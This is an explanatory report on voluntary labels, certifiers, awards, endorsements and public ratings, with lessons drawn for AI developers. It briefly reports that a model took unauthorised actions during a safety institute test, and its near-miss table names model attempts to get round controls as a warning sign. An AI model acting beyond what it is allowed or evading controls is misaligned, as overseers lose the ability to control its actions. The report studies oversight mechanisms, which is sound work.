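Companies can also lie to get a label. From 1992, Energy Star let most manufacturers certify their own products. To test how easily somebody could abuse this, investigators at GAO, Congress's audit office, invented four manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks (GAO, *Energy Star Program*, 2010).

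The investigators then submitted 20 products that did not exist. Energy Star certified 15, rejected 2 and had not answered about the other 3 when the investigation ended. It approved a computer monitor within 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. Officials said that probably nobody had read the clock's description, because the efficiency figures looked plausible. Energy Star also certified an air cleaner that the investigators had illustrated with a photograph of a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it.

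Implausible figures did not stop an application either. The investigators submitted a dehumidifier that they claimed was 20% more efficient than the best one on Energy Star's list. Energy Star asked whether the figure was right and accepted an email confirming it. Real companies also found two of the invented manufacturers through the programme and asked to buy their products.

Sixteen of the products needed no third-party verification, and Energy Star rejected none of them. Of the four that did need it, Energy Star rejected two after checking with the designated outside body. It certified a third, the air cleaner, because officials took the applicant's word that it met a safety standard and never contacted the laboratory. The fourth got no answer. These numbers are small, but they suggest that requiring outside verification works only if somebody contacts the verifier.

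The test showed how easily a dishonest firm could get the label, but not how many real firms had done so. GAO did not test Energy Star's checks on products already on sale. Competitors did some of this checking by testing each other's appliances. After rivals complained about LG's refrigerators, the Department of Energy ordered the company to remove the label from some of them. Houde's evidence that the label made refrigerators more efficient comes from the years when firms certified their own products, so a scheme with weak entry checks can still do some good if most applicants are honest.

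AI developers are less able to police each other this way, because a rival can test a released model but cannot inspect the company that developed it.

Energy Star changed its rules within months. *Energy Star to Require Third-Party Testing* (Schwartz, 2010) reported in September that all products carrying the label would need third-party certification. Certifiers also began to retest products after approval, and Energy Star required them to cover at least 10% of certified models.

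### More labels can mean less information

Hundreds of environmental labels are in use worldwide. Competition between them could help, since a strict label suits ambitious companies and an easier one may bring in companies that would otherwise do nothing. But an easier label can also draw companies away from the strict one.

A second label can either reduce or increase pollution. Suppose that in an industry of 100 factories, a campaign group launches a label that requires each member to cut its pollution by 10 tonnes. Forty factories join, for a total cut of 400 tonnes. The industry's trade association then launches a label that requires a cut of only 4 tonnes. Customers cannot tell the two labels apart, so 30 of the original members switch to the easier one, and 40 new factories adopt it. The total cut is now (10 × 10) + (70 × 4) = 380 tonnes, so the second label has increased pollution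 by 20 tonnes, even though 80 factories hold a label instead of 40.

If only 20 of the original members had switched, the total would have risen to 440 tonnes. Each factory that switches adds 6 tonnes of pollution and each new member removes 4, so the total depends on how many there are of each. More factories switch if customers confuse the labels. A trade association that wanted to protect its members from a demanding standard would therefore have a reason to make its label look like the campaign group's.

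A large number of labels also makes each one harder to interpret, because a customer who sees an unfamiliar label does not know whether its standard is strict. If customers think there is only a 10% chance that a company's product is good, a label that only good products could get would remove all doubt. But if any product can get half of the labels on the market, an unfamiliar label should raise the customer's estimate only to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. If nine in ten labels are that easy to get, the estimate rises to just 11%, and the label is almost worthless to the company.

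This hurts companies that have really improved, because a label was supposed to prove it. A company with a good reputation can do without one. Customers can avoid the problem by learning what each label requires, but labels appeal to them mainly because they save this work.

### The certified company chooses and pays the certifier

When several certifiers offer similar marks, a company can go to the most lenient one. It can also apply to all of them and benefit from an honest mistake. If five independent certifiers each have a 30% chance of wrongly passing a careless developer, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The developer can then display that certificate and hide the refusals unless the certifiers publish them.

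A certifier that refuses an applicant may also lose a customer. *Why so skeptical?* (Lins, Greulich and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies usually pay between $2,500 and $75,000 a year for a web seal. It also reports that the US Federal Trade Commission fined TRUSTe, the privacy certifier whose members Edelman studied, $200,000 for letting more than 1,000 websites show its seal without adequate checks. At the lowest of those prices, 1,000 seals would bring in $2.5 million a year, so a fine of that size may do little to deter a certifier from skimping on checks. Losing its reputation could cost it more, if customers notice.

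The market for checking AI has the same conflict of interest. BSI, the UK's national standards body, also sells AI certificates. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and noted that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, including many AI developers. It had just published ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that audit AI management systems. The standard covers auditors' skills, independence and procedures, according to ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems*.

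An accreditation body can use such standards to check the certifiers. In January 2026 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, accredited BSI to certify AI management systems, its first such accreditation. Accreditation confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes a separate, government-supported consortium that will spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics for individual assurers and a list of the skills they need.

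BSI has a commercial interest in these rules, which could drive away cheaper competitors. It sells training and consultancy as well as certificates, although it promises in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* not to provide consultancy and certification to the same client where the two might conflict. Accreditation and codes of ethics should catch the worst certifiers, but they do not remove the conflict of interest, because the company being certified still chooses and pays the certifier.

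### The European Union restricts unverified labels

The European Union adopted Directive 2024/825 in response to misleading environmental labels. Since 27 September 2026, it has prohibited companies from showing consumers a sustainability label unless a public authority established it or it rests on a certification scheme with independent monitoring. It also bans generic claims such as "eco-friendly" without recognised excellent environmental performance, and claims about a whole product that are true of only part of it.

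The ban should reduce the number of labels companies award themselves. The remaining labels may still be lax, because a scheme can have independent auditors but an undemanding standard, as Responsible Care did.

A second proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have gone further by requiring companies to have their environmental claims verified before using them. In June 2025 the European Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final negotiations were called off.

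The new rules cover environmental and social characteristics, so it is unclear whether they would apply to an AI safety seal. A company that invented such a seal and awarded it to itself might still be breaking general consumer law if the seal deceived people.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The most established certificate for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which appeared in late 2023 and applies the approach of ISO 14001 to AI. An auditor checks that an organisation has an AI policy, has named who is responsible for it, and assesses its systems' risks and likely effects on people. The organisation must also audit itself and correct the failures it finds. BMTA's *BSI achieves first UKAS accreditation for AI management system certification* (2026) describes the standard as a structured framework for governing how an organisation develops and uses AI.

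The auditor does not decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release. One reason is that the standard has to suit any organisation, including one that only uses AI made by somebody else. The accountancy firm KPMG Australia and the cybersecurity company Darktrace both hold the certificate, for example. Another reason is that a management certificate normally lasts three years, and a frontier developer may replace its models several times in that period. Certifying the procedures avoids starting again with each model, but the buyer has to assume that good procedures produced a good model.

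The certificate also has a stated scope, which can be a single division or group of products. A company that advertises the certificate without mentioning its scope presents a part as the whole, as Royal Caribbean did with its ships.

Anthropic, a frontier developer, announced that it had received the certificate in January 2025. Eighteen months later, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. This confirms that a certified developer can still have a serious incident. It does not prove that the certificate was useless, because Anthropic's procedures might have been worse without it, and the standard was not designed to guarantee that a model would behave.

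Buyers could also confuse the certificate with proof of legal compliance. The EU's AI Act has its own quality management standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) says that following it gives a company a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume the company complies with the act unless they find otherwise. According to IT Brief New Zealand, ISO/IEC 42001 covers how organisations manage AI more broadly.

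### New seals for AI products

Certifiers have begun to offer marks for products as well as organisations. In October 2026 BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometric systems, the performance of language models and the management of product risks (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The language model scheme tests a model that a company has adapted for its own use against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. BSI also audits AI agents for a certificate from the company AIUC.

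Germany's TÜV organisations, best known abroad for inspecting cars, have completed a pilot of a joint AI certificate and will offer it as a regular service from 2027. A software company, a state police force and a care advice service took part in the pilot. According to TÜV-Verband's *TÜV-Organisationen bringen KI-Zertifizierung in den Regelbetrieb*, the certificate will cover the quality and safety of AI systems in the setting where a customer uses them.

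Private firms are entering the market too. AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026) announced a seal for products in November 2026. The company calls itself the first independent firm to rate AI governance.

The table compares the schemes whose subject is clearest, and shows what a buyer would still need to find out.

| Scheme | What it assesses | What the buyer still needs to find out |
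|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Whether a particular model is safe |
| BSI's language model assessment | A model as one company has adapted it | How the original developer trained and secured the model |
| AIUC's certificate | An AI agent's safety, security, reliability and controls | Whether the next model inside the agent will behave the same way |
| TÜV's joint certificate | A system in a particular use | How it would behave in a different use |

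Testing a system where it will be used addresses the buyer's question more directly than auditing an office, but it covers less. A TÜV certificate could show that a chatbot gives sound advice about nursing care even if the company that trained the underlying model had weak protection against theft or little idea how the model would behave for other users. Most of these schemes target businesses that use AI, so even a very good one might have little effect on the few companies that build frontier models.

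The organisations selling these marks have shown that people want them. In a survey for BSI, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. In TÜV's survey, 73% of respondents said voluntary certificates and seals from independent bodies were important. Neither figure is evidence that a certificate makes anybody safer. There seems to be no published study of whether ISO/IEC 42001 or the newer seals have changed safety practice at AI developers.

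Many ordinary companies are now seeking the certificate, so researchers could compare their incident records and test results before and after certification with those of similar companies on a waiting list. Until someone does such a study, the closest evidence is the mixed record of ISO 14001.

### How people read AI labels

Labels can also fail because people misunderstand or do not believe them. Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, interviewed 16 people, mostly engineers and other users of AI, about a label modelled on the EU's energy label. The label graded image-recognition models on criteria such as accuracy and energy use. One interviewee compared it to shopping for a washing machine and called it "very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

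Interviewees liked the label's simplicity, and some began to pay more attention to energy use after seeing it on the label. This is a small sign that a label can direct effort towards whatever it displays. Trust depended most on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer seemed. Interviewees disagreed about whether developers could certify themselves. Five of the 16 interviewees had worked with one of the researchers before, and the label did not cover safety, so the study is better evidence of how people talk about labels than of how they would act on a safety mark.

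Experiments have had mixed results on whether AI labels raise trust. According to a study that Fischer and colleagues cite, this may be because a label helps most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, since people have already made up their minds about very good and very bad systems.

A label that people doubt may be worse than no label. In an online experiment with 757 people, Lins and colleagues found that participants became sceptical of a web seal when it seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical participants tended to suspect the company of trying to manipulate them, trusted it less and felt less protected. If people react to AI seals in the same way, a careful developer could lose trust by displaying a seal that careless developers have discredited.

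This reaction protects buyers only if they can recognise a bad seal. TRUSTe's seal was well known, but it still appeared on untrustworthy sites more often than expected by chance. Buyers may be too suspicious of a new mark from an unknown certifier and not suspicious enough of an established one that has lowered its standards.

### Safety scores that measure something else

A developer can engage in safetywashing without any label, by publishing a good score on a test that has "safety" in its name. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argues that many AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, partly measure a model's general capability. A developer could then present ordinary technical progress as progress in safety.

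A hypothetical benchmark checks whether models avoid repeating common falsehoods. Three successive models score 50, 65 and 80 on it, and 55, 70 and 85 on a test of general ability, so the safety score is always 5 points below the ability score. A fourth model scores 86 for safety and 90 for ability. Its developer can truthfully announce a 6-point improvement in safety, but based on the earlier pattern, greater ability explains all but 1 of those points.

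The 6 points may still be worth having. A model that makes fewer mistakes when giving medical advice is safer for the patient, whatever the reason. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to make their models more capable, so an award for that improvement would mostly reward what they would have done anyway. In other areas, greater ability makes a model more dangerous, such as when it gets better at breaking into computer networks. A rater who wants to reward additional effort should therefore compare models of similar ability, or choose tests on which more capable models do not automatically do better.

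Vague safety claims are also easy to find in AI. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the model cards for the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights are public. Model cards describe what a model can do and where it may fail. All but two of the models had one, and about three quarters had a section or field specifically on safety.

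Many of these passages contained little more than a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developer had tested it or when it had failed. That warning is true of almost any language model, so it doesn't help a user choose between them. Nearly all developers would still get full marks if they were scored only on whether they had a model card.

Chae and colleagues measured the depth of documentation by counting words related to safety and governance, a crude method, since a long but empty disclaimer could score well. Meta and Google used more of these words than most developers, and the counts varied more with the developer than with the model's popularity. The number of downloads was almost unrelated to how much a model card covered, so developers who document their models more fully do not seem to gain many users by it.

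## Do awards and endorsements make firms safer?

Unlike labels, awards and endorsements often lack a written standard. The best evidence on whether such recognition changes behaviour comes from studies of individuals, and their results conflict.

### Awards for individuals

In *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, Gallus (2017) avoided selection effects by choosing award winners at random. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, she took the newcomers to German-language Wikipedia, removed vandals, advertisers and duplicate accounts, and drew 150 winners from the roughly 370 people left. Each winner got a digital award called "Edelweiss with Star" and a place on a public list. The winners did not know they had been chosen at random. The award carried no money, and because most editors use pseudonyms, it could not help their careers.

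Of the 1,617 winners, 42% were active again in the following month, compared with 35% of the 2,390 people who had not won. For edits to articles alone, the figures were 36% and 32%. Winners were also more likely to be active in each of the next four quarters. Gallus suggests that the award made newcomers feel they belonged to the community. Her main measure was whether people stayed, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the quality of their work.

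Robinson, Gallus and colleagues later found, in *The demotivating effect (and unintended message) of awards*, that an award can backfire. Their experiment covered 15,329 Californian pupils who had perfect attendance in at least one month of autumn 2015. In January 2016, a third received a surprise certificate for it, a third received a letter offering a certificate for perfect attendance in February, and the rest received nothing.

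Pupils given the surprise certificate missed 8.3% more school in February than those given nothing, a difference of only 0.06 of a day per pupil. Offering a certificate made no difference on average that month. In March, after the offer had ended, pupils who had been offered one missed 8.9% more school than the comparison group. The March result is less certain because the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance.

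Follow-up survey experiments suggest that the awards gave the impression that perfect attendance was neither normal nor expected, so a pupil with a certificate could conclude that he had already done more than enough. Only 2% of surveyed teachers predicted that a surprise award would reduce attendance.

An award can also reduce effort on other work. *The Dark Side of Employee Awards* (Roberto, 2013) describes an attendance award at one of an American laundry company's five plants. Workers with no unexcused absence or lateness in a month were recognized in front of their colleagues and entered a draw for a $75 gift card. *Motivational Spillovers from Awards* (Gubler, Larkin and Pierce, 2016) found that workers there who had often been late became more punctual, but only while they could still win. Workers whose attendance had been above average before the award became 8% less efficient at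 laundry work. The researchers think these workers felt it was unfair that nobody had rewarded their good attendance before.

Some employees also called in sick to stay eligible, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Motivational workplace award programs not as effective as thought* (2013), which summarises an early version of the study. That version estimated that the plant's productivity fell by 1.4% overall. However, the plant had chosen to introduce the award, so something else about the plant might explain part of the change.

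These results are easier to reconcile if the effect of an award depends on whether people already had a duty to do what it rewards. The Wikipedia newcomers had no duty to keep contributing. The school and the laundry praised people for turning up, which they were supposed to do anyway. Roberto reports that the laundry company's executives ended the scheme after less than a year because they felt it rewarded behaviour they should be able to expect.

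### What carries over to companies

An award for testing a model before release could similarly suggest that testing is exceptional, when the organiser wants it to be routine. Executives might treat the prize as proof that they have done enough. The laundry study is a warning for any developer whose safety staff worked hard before the award existed, especially if the credit goes to colleagues who have just started.

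But companies have motives that the Wikipedia editors and the pupils did not. A company can advertise an award to customers and recruits, whereas Gallus deliberately chose an award with no material benefit. A commercial motive could make an award more powerful, or it could make companies try harder to game it. Responsibility is also spread across more people in a company, so a prize may please the chief executive without affecting the engineer who decides whether to delay a test.

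The studies apply most directly to awards that a developer gives its own staff. For example, a company could honour employees who report safety problems, and introduce the award in randomly chosen teams first to see whether reporting improves. The evidence suggests rewarding unusual contributions, such as finding a serious flaw in another team's system, rather than basic duties, such as completing safety training.

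### A government honour for safe workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, has honoured workplaces for exemplary safety management since 1982 through its Voluntary Protection Programs. To join, a workplace must have an injury rate below its industry's average and pass an on-site review, which usually takes three to five people about four days. Members get public recognition and exemption from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects after a death or a complaint.

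OSHA's evaluation for 2024, *Voluntary Protection Programs*, reports that the 1,006 members with fixed, non-construction sites had an average injury rate 53% below that of their industries. OSHA estimates that they avoided 3,605 injuries. The comparison is nearly circular, because a workplace normally needs a below-average rate to join. If, for example, the same workplaces' rate would have been 45% below average without the programme, the programme prevented only about 540 injuries.

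GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) criticised this kind of evidence. OSHA had not compared members with similar workplaces outside the programme. OSHA had commissioned a study from the polling firm Gallup, but only 34% of members completed the questionnaire, nobody checked their answers, and the study did not account for other possible causes of a change in injuries.

The injury figures were also doubtful. Among the members GAO could check, 35% had reported an injury rate that differed from the one OSHA's reviewers recorded. A workplace that needs a low injury count to keep its status can get one by hiding injuries as well as by preventing them. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

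OSHA was also slow to take the honour away. GAO found that 32 workers had died at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. Seventeen sites stayed in the programme until their next regular review, including one with three separate deaths. Another kept the highest status despite seven serious violations related to a death. Five sites withdrew, OSHA put five on conditional status for a year, and it had not yet reviewed the other three. OSHA had a reason to be lenient, since it wanted the programme to grow and gave its regional offices yearly targets for new members.

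Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 13% of members had above-average injury rates or had been cited for breaking safety rules. A site with a high injury rate could stay in the programme for up to six years. OSHA replied that the injury rate was one of many factors it considered and that the vast majority of members had exemplary systems, which may be true. The programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008, so the deaths do not show that its members were more dangerous than other workplaces.

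According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Model Workplaces*, OSHA later began automatically removing sites from the programme after work-related deaths or particularly serious violations, a change that followed the centre's 2011 investigation. In June 2026 OSHA created an "Elite" level for sites that have held the highest status for at least 15 years in a row and meet other criteria (J. J. Keller, *OSHA updates VPP policy*, 2026). Holding the highest status for that long is good evidence of safety only if OSHA removes sites that no longer deserve it.

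### Deepwater Horizon

Even an accurate injury rate reveals little about the risk of a disaster. On 20 April 2010, a blowout at BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico destroyed Transocean's drilling rig Deepwater Horizon and killed 11 workers. The two companies had won 15 safety awards between them over several years, according to EHS Today's *A Better Process Safety Management System Might Have Revealed Deepwater Horizon Deficiencies*. Investigators from the US Chemical Safety Board said the criteria for these awards focused on personal safety and did not accurately measure how well a company controlled major hazards.

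Personal safety means protecting workers from common accidents such as falls and crushed fingers. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials under control, so that a leak does not become an explosion. A company can be good at personal safety and bad at process safety, since handrails and gloves don't prevent blowouts. In CSB's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations*, the board's chairman says several earlier investigations had also found companies watching injury rates while virtually overlooking process safety.

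Process Engineering's *Beware of safety awards* recounts an earlier BP disaster. In March 2005, contract workers at the company's Texas City refinery went to a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record. Shortly after they returned, an explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. Graham reports a similar contrast in *Safety Awards for Big Polluters*. The US mine-safety regulator gave the coal company Massey Energy three awards in the year before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 miners.

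After the blowout, Transocean called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our company's history" in a filing on executive pay, based on the rate and severity of incidents. It paid its executives two-thirds of their target safety bonus, according to Gilbert and Tracy (2011), in *2010 Safest Year In Company History” Says Transocean*. After public criticism, the executives gave the money to the families of the dead, as SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim’s Families* (2011) reports.

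A company's injury rate can improve even in a year when workers die. Suppose a company with 10,000 employees has 100 injuries in one year, a rate of 1 per 100 employees. The next year it has 70 minor injuries and 11 deaths. Its rate falls 19%, to 0.81, because a death counts the same as a minor injury. Transocean's measure also took account of severity, but evidently not enough to change the result.

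The company could have ignored the formula. The National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner* (2011) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that it had withheld all executive bonuses for 2009 after four deaths. Judges can therefore use their discretion to correct a misleading measure, but they may not always do so.

The offshore regulator also used discretion in its own awards. In Bud's Offshore Energy's *US Offshore Program* (2022), a former official recalls that inspectors found no violations on BP's production platforms in 2008, and that BP became a finalist in the 2009 round. He says the award went to Devon Energy because BP's drilling record was worse and inspectors had concerns that the production figures did not show. His account dates from long after the disaster. If it is accurate, people who had visited the rigs knew something important that the main statistics did not show.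 Losing the award did not prevent the blowout less than a year later, and Process Engineering reports that BP was again a finalist when it happened.

These cases do not prove that safety awards make disasters more likely. Large companies operate more rigs and mines than small ones and may also win more awards, so a disaster will often happen at a company that has won many. To test whether awards predict accidents, a researcher would need the accident records of all the winners and of similar companies that did not win. The Deepwater Horizon case supports the narrower conclusion that an award for few injuries is poor evidence that a company has catastrophic risks under control.

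Judges cannot reliably tell careful companies from careless ones by counting disasters, because there are too few. Suppose a careful company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 1 in 50 chance. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe is 99.5% for the careful company and about 90% for the careless one. If a judge starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either kind, five clean years should raise the judge's estimate that it is careful from 50% to only about 52%.

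Near misses and neglected repairs are more informative than disasters because they are more common. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that both companies had earlier near misses whose lessons could have helped at Macondo. The table gives examples of both kinds of measure from the CSB, with possible equivalents at an AI developer.

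| Kind of measure | Oil and gas | Possible equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Routine safety | Injury rate, days off work, refresher training | Share of harmful requests refused, staff training |
| Warning signs of disaster | Leaks of oil or gas, surges of fluid into a well and the crew's response, overdue safety work | Attempts by models to get round controls, speed of the staff's response, overdue security fixes |

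An award for having few warning signs would encourage developers to stop looking for them. It would be better to reward developers for how quickly and thoroughly they respond to the warning signs they find.

### Awards in AI

An AI award may have little to do with severe risks. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on predicting the structure of proteins. Scientists judged a scientific achievement, so the prize is no evidence of how carefully his company releases its models. Adversa AI's 2026 award for "Safety and Alignment" concerned a testing product, not the conduct of a company that trains frontier models.

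None of the studies described above tested an award to an AI developer, so any estimate of the likely effect relies on analogy. A prize for publishing a safety policy or refusing obviously dangerous requests would resemble the school certificate, since developers should be doing these things anyway. It would also lead developers to focus on whatever the judges can measure. A prize for an unusual step that requires some sacrifice, such as telling competitors about a serious flaw in one's own model, would be closer to the Wikipedia award.

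The judges would also need better evidence than an entry form. They could ask for records of near misses and interview safety staff in private, as the offshore regulator consulted its inspectors. If no company deserved the prize, they could withhold it and explain why.

### Endorsements

Endorsers may have more influence over AI developers than prize judges do. A respected safety researcher can recommend an employer to students. Careers advisers such as 80,000 Hours, which helps people find jobs that it thinks do the most good, have listed jobs at leading developers. Officials can lend companies prestige by hosting their leaders, as the White House did for a signing ceremony in 2023.

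Supporters argue that expert approval steers talent and goodwill to the more careful developer. It matters most to newcomers who know nobody inside the companies. If experts refused to distinguish between developers, a careful company would get no credit from the people best able to judge it. Gallus's experiment gives this some support, because recognition from established members of a community made newcomers more likely to stay in it. An AI developer whose staff feel part of the safety community may similarly keep sharing research with it and listening to its criticism.

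An endorsement that moves safety researchers from one developer to another reduces risk through that move only if they are more useful at the second. Suppose it persuades ten researchers to join a careful developer instead of a careless one. If the careful developer acts on their findings, each might reduce risk by 3 units there and only 1 at the careless developer, so the endorsement raises the total reduction from 10 units to 30. But the careless developer may have more serious faults and fewer people looking for them. If each researcher would have reduced risk by 5 units there, the endorsement lowers the total reduction from 50 units to 30.

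Supporters can answer that a careless company is unlikely to let its safety researchers fix the worst faults. Critics reply that an endorsement also attracts engineers who make the company's models more powerful, which may speed up the race that worries the endorser. Supporters accept this drawback if they believe a careful company must be among the leaders to influence the rest. That belief is hard to test, for the same reason that nobody can be sure whether Anthropic's example led its rivals to adopt safety frameworks.

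The other main objection is that endorsements can make a company look safer than it is. An expert may approve of one policy, as Yoshua Bengio did with particular promises in the Seoul commitments, but the public may take this to mean that the company is safe. The company can also keep quoting the approval after its conduct has changed.

Endorsers also have reasons not to withdraw their support. They would have to admit a mistake, and they might lose access to the company or fall out with friends who work there. OSHA's record suggests this reluctance can be strong. OSHA had inspectors, legal powers and written rules, yet it kept many sites on its list of model workplaces after workers had died there. An individual researcher has none of these and may never learn about a failure inside the company.

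Defenders of endorsements reply that silence can also mislead, because it leaves the public with only the companies' own accounts. They can also argue that a friendly critic may win changes in private that a hostile one could not. This is plausible, but outsiders can rarely check it, and an endorser who has become too close to a company could sincerely make the same claim.

A more specific endorsement would meet some of these objections. For example, a researcher could endorse a developer's plan for outside testing, list the conditions that would end the endorsement, and let it expire after a year unless renewed. The researcher could then withdraw support without a public quarrel, simply by not renewing it. A careers adviser could recommend particular safety teams, review the list after each serious incident, and ask the people placed there whether managers acted on their work.

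## Have public ratings changed AI developers' practice?

A company with a poor rating can improve what the rater wants to measure, or only what the rater can see. For example, a law school that wants to climb a ranking can teach better, or it can give its unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that more of them count as employed. Voluntary schemes in other industries have produced both responses. Energy Star led to more efficient refrigerators, while some workers at workplaces honoured by OSHA were allegedly pressured not to report injuries.

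Public ratings of AI developers are about three years old, and two of them have run for several editions. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores how much companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades their safety practice more broadly. Changes in the scores alone are weak evidence of the ratings' effect, because there are few similar unrated companies to compare against. It is more useful to know why a score changed and whether the company did something it would not have done without the rating.

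### How Stanford scores transparency

A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. The Stanford index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. They cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a model, the model's abilities and risks, and its use after release.

A company earns a point on the Foundation Model Transparency Index by disclosing something, whether or not it does that thing well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the latest edition, includes an indicator for whether a developer discloses its risk thresholds, such as the level of danger at which it would not release a model. A reckless developer that published very permissive thresholds could therefore score higher on this indicator than a careful one that kept its thresholds secret.

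For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, the researchers searched for public information about ten companies and let each company contest its score. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Rishi Bommasani, one of the project's leaders, said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

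### Companies disclosed more in 2024

The second edition, in May 2024, used the same 100 indicators, but this time the researchers asked 19 companies to write a report addressing each indicator, and 14 did. The average score rose to 58 and the highest to 85.

Much of the gain came from information that the companies had never published before. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators, and at AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer the new information accounted for about half of their points. Several companies revealed how much computing power they had used to train their main models, and others explained how they enforced their rules for users.

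These reports are the clearest evidence that a rating has changed what AI developers do. The companies wrote them for the index, only seven months after its first edition, so other causes had little time to take effect. Some of the facts might have come out later anyway, in a technical paper or a lawsuit, but probably not all.

However, companies can gain points by disclosing more without changing their practice. Several did so by clarifying that they did not use human workers to create training data, which was useful to outsiders but did not change how the companies trained their models.

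The companies with the worst scores in 2023 improved the most. Amazon rose from 12 to 41 and AI21 Labs from 25 to 75. Among the companies the index has followed throughout, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023, and Meta gained only 6 points and OpenAI only 1. A very bad score may embarrass a company into responding when a mediocre one would not, but a company near the bottom also has more easy points to gain. The researchers also relied on their own searches in 2023, so some of the lowest scorers may have had information that was hard to find.

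### Why the average fell in 2025

In the third edition (December 2025), the average dropped to about 41. The table shows the nine companies that the researchers scored in both 2024 and 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
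| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 |

The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. Most of the 17-point fall in the headline average therefore came from changes in which companies the index covered. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22, and the companies that dropped out had averaged more than 60.

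The average score fell by only 6 points because IBM's and Writer's scores rose sharply. The average for the other seven companies fell by 15 points, from 54 to 39.

Stricter scoring explains part of that decline. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and the rest were revised. A company could previously get a point for a vague description of what its model could do, but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. Some changes made points easier to get, such as asking for only the five largest sources of each kind of data, but Wan and colleagues generally meant to make them harder to get.

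Companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power, but in 2025 it did not name a supplier. AI21 Labs no longer disclosed how much data it had used. Meta had once given the number of chips it used for training, but for its newer model it gave only the type of chip and the total hours of use.

Some of the withdrawn information mattered more for safety. OpenAI had described how automated systems and human reviewers detected misuse of GPT-4, and how it warned, suspended or banned the people responsible. It wrote much less about enforcement in its document for the later model o3. Meta had listed the kinds of harmful behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4.

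Nine unchanged indicators are too few to show exactly how much of the fall came from stricter scoring and how much from greater secrecy. Mistral's score also fell because its main model in 2025 was closed, whereas it had previously entered a model whose weights anyone could download.

### A score depends partly on the company's cooperation

Companies were also less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not consider itself an AI developer.

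The researchers wrote the reports for six companies that did not submit their own, including Anthropic and Mistral. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own. Companies that refuse to write a report may be more secretive in general, but writing one also lets a company reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises its staff.

Companies could then respond to their provisional scores, and their responses raised the final scores by almost 10 points on average. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. A company could therefore improve its score considerably by assigning someone to answer the researchers' questions.

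This makes Anthropic's 5-point fall hard to interpret. Anthropic wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, although it discussed the later report with the researchers at length. That change and the new indicators could easily account for the fall, even if Anthropic became no more secretive. The falls at Meta and OpenAI are harder to attribute to changes in method, since both companies wrote their own reports in both years and withdrew specific information.

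### IBM had a reason to lead

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. It disclosed six things that no other company did, and also reported that developing one of its models had cost about $10 million. Almost all of its answers followed the format of the researchers' examples, which strongly suggests that the index influenced what IBM published. Following the format produced specific information that outsiders can compare, though it could also be a way to collect points with little effort.

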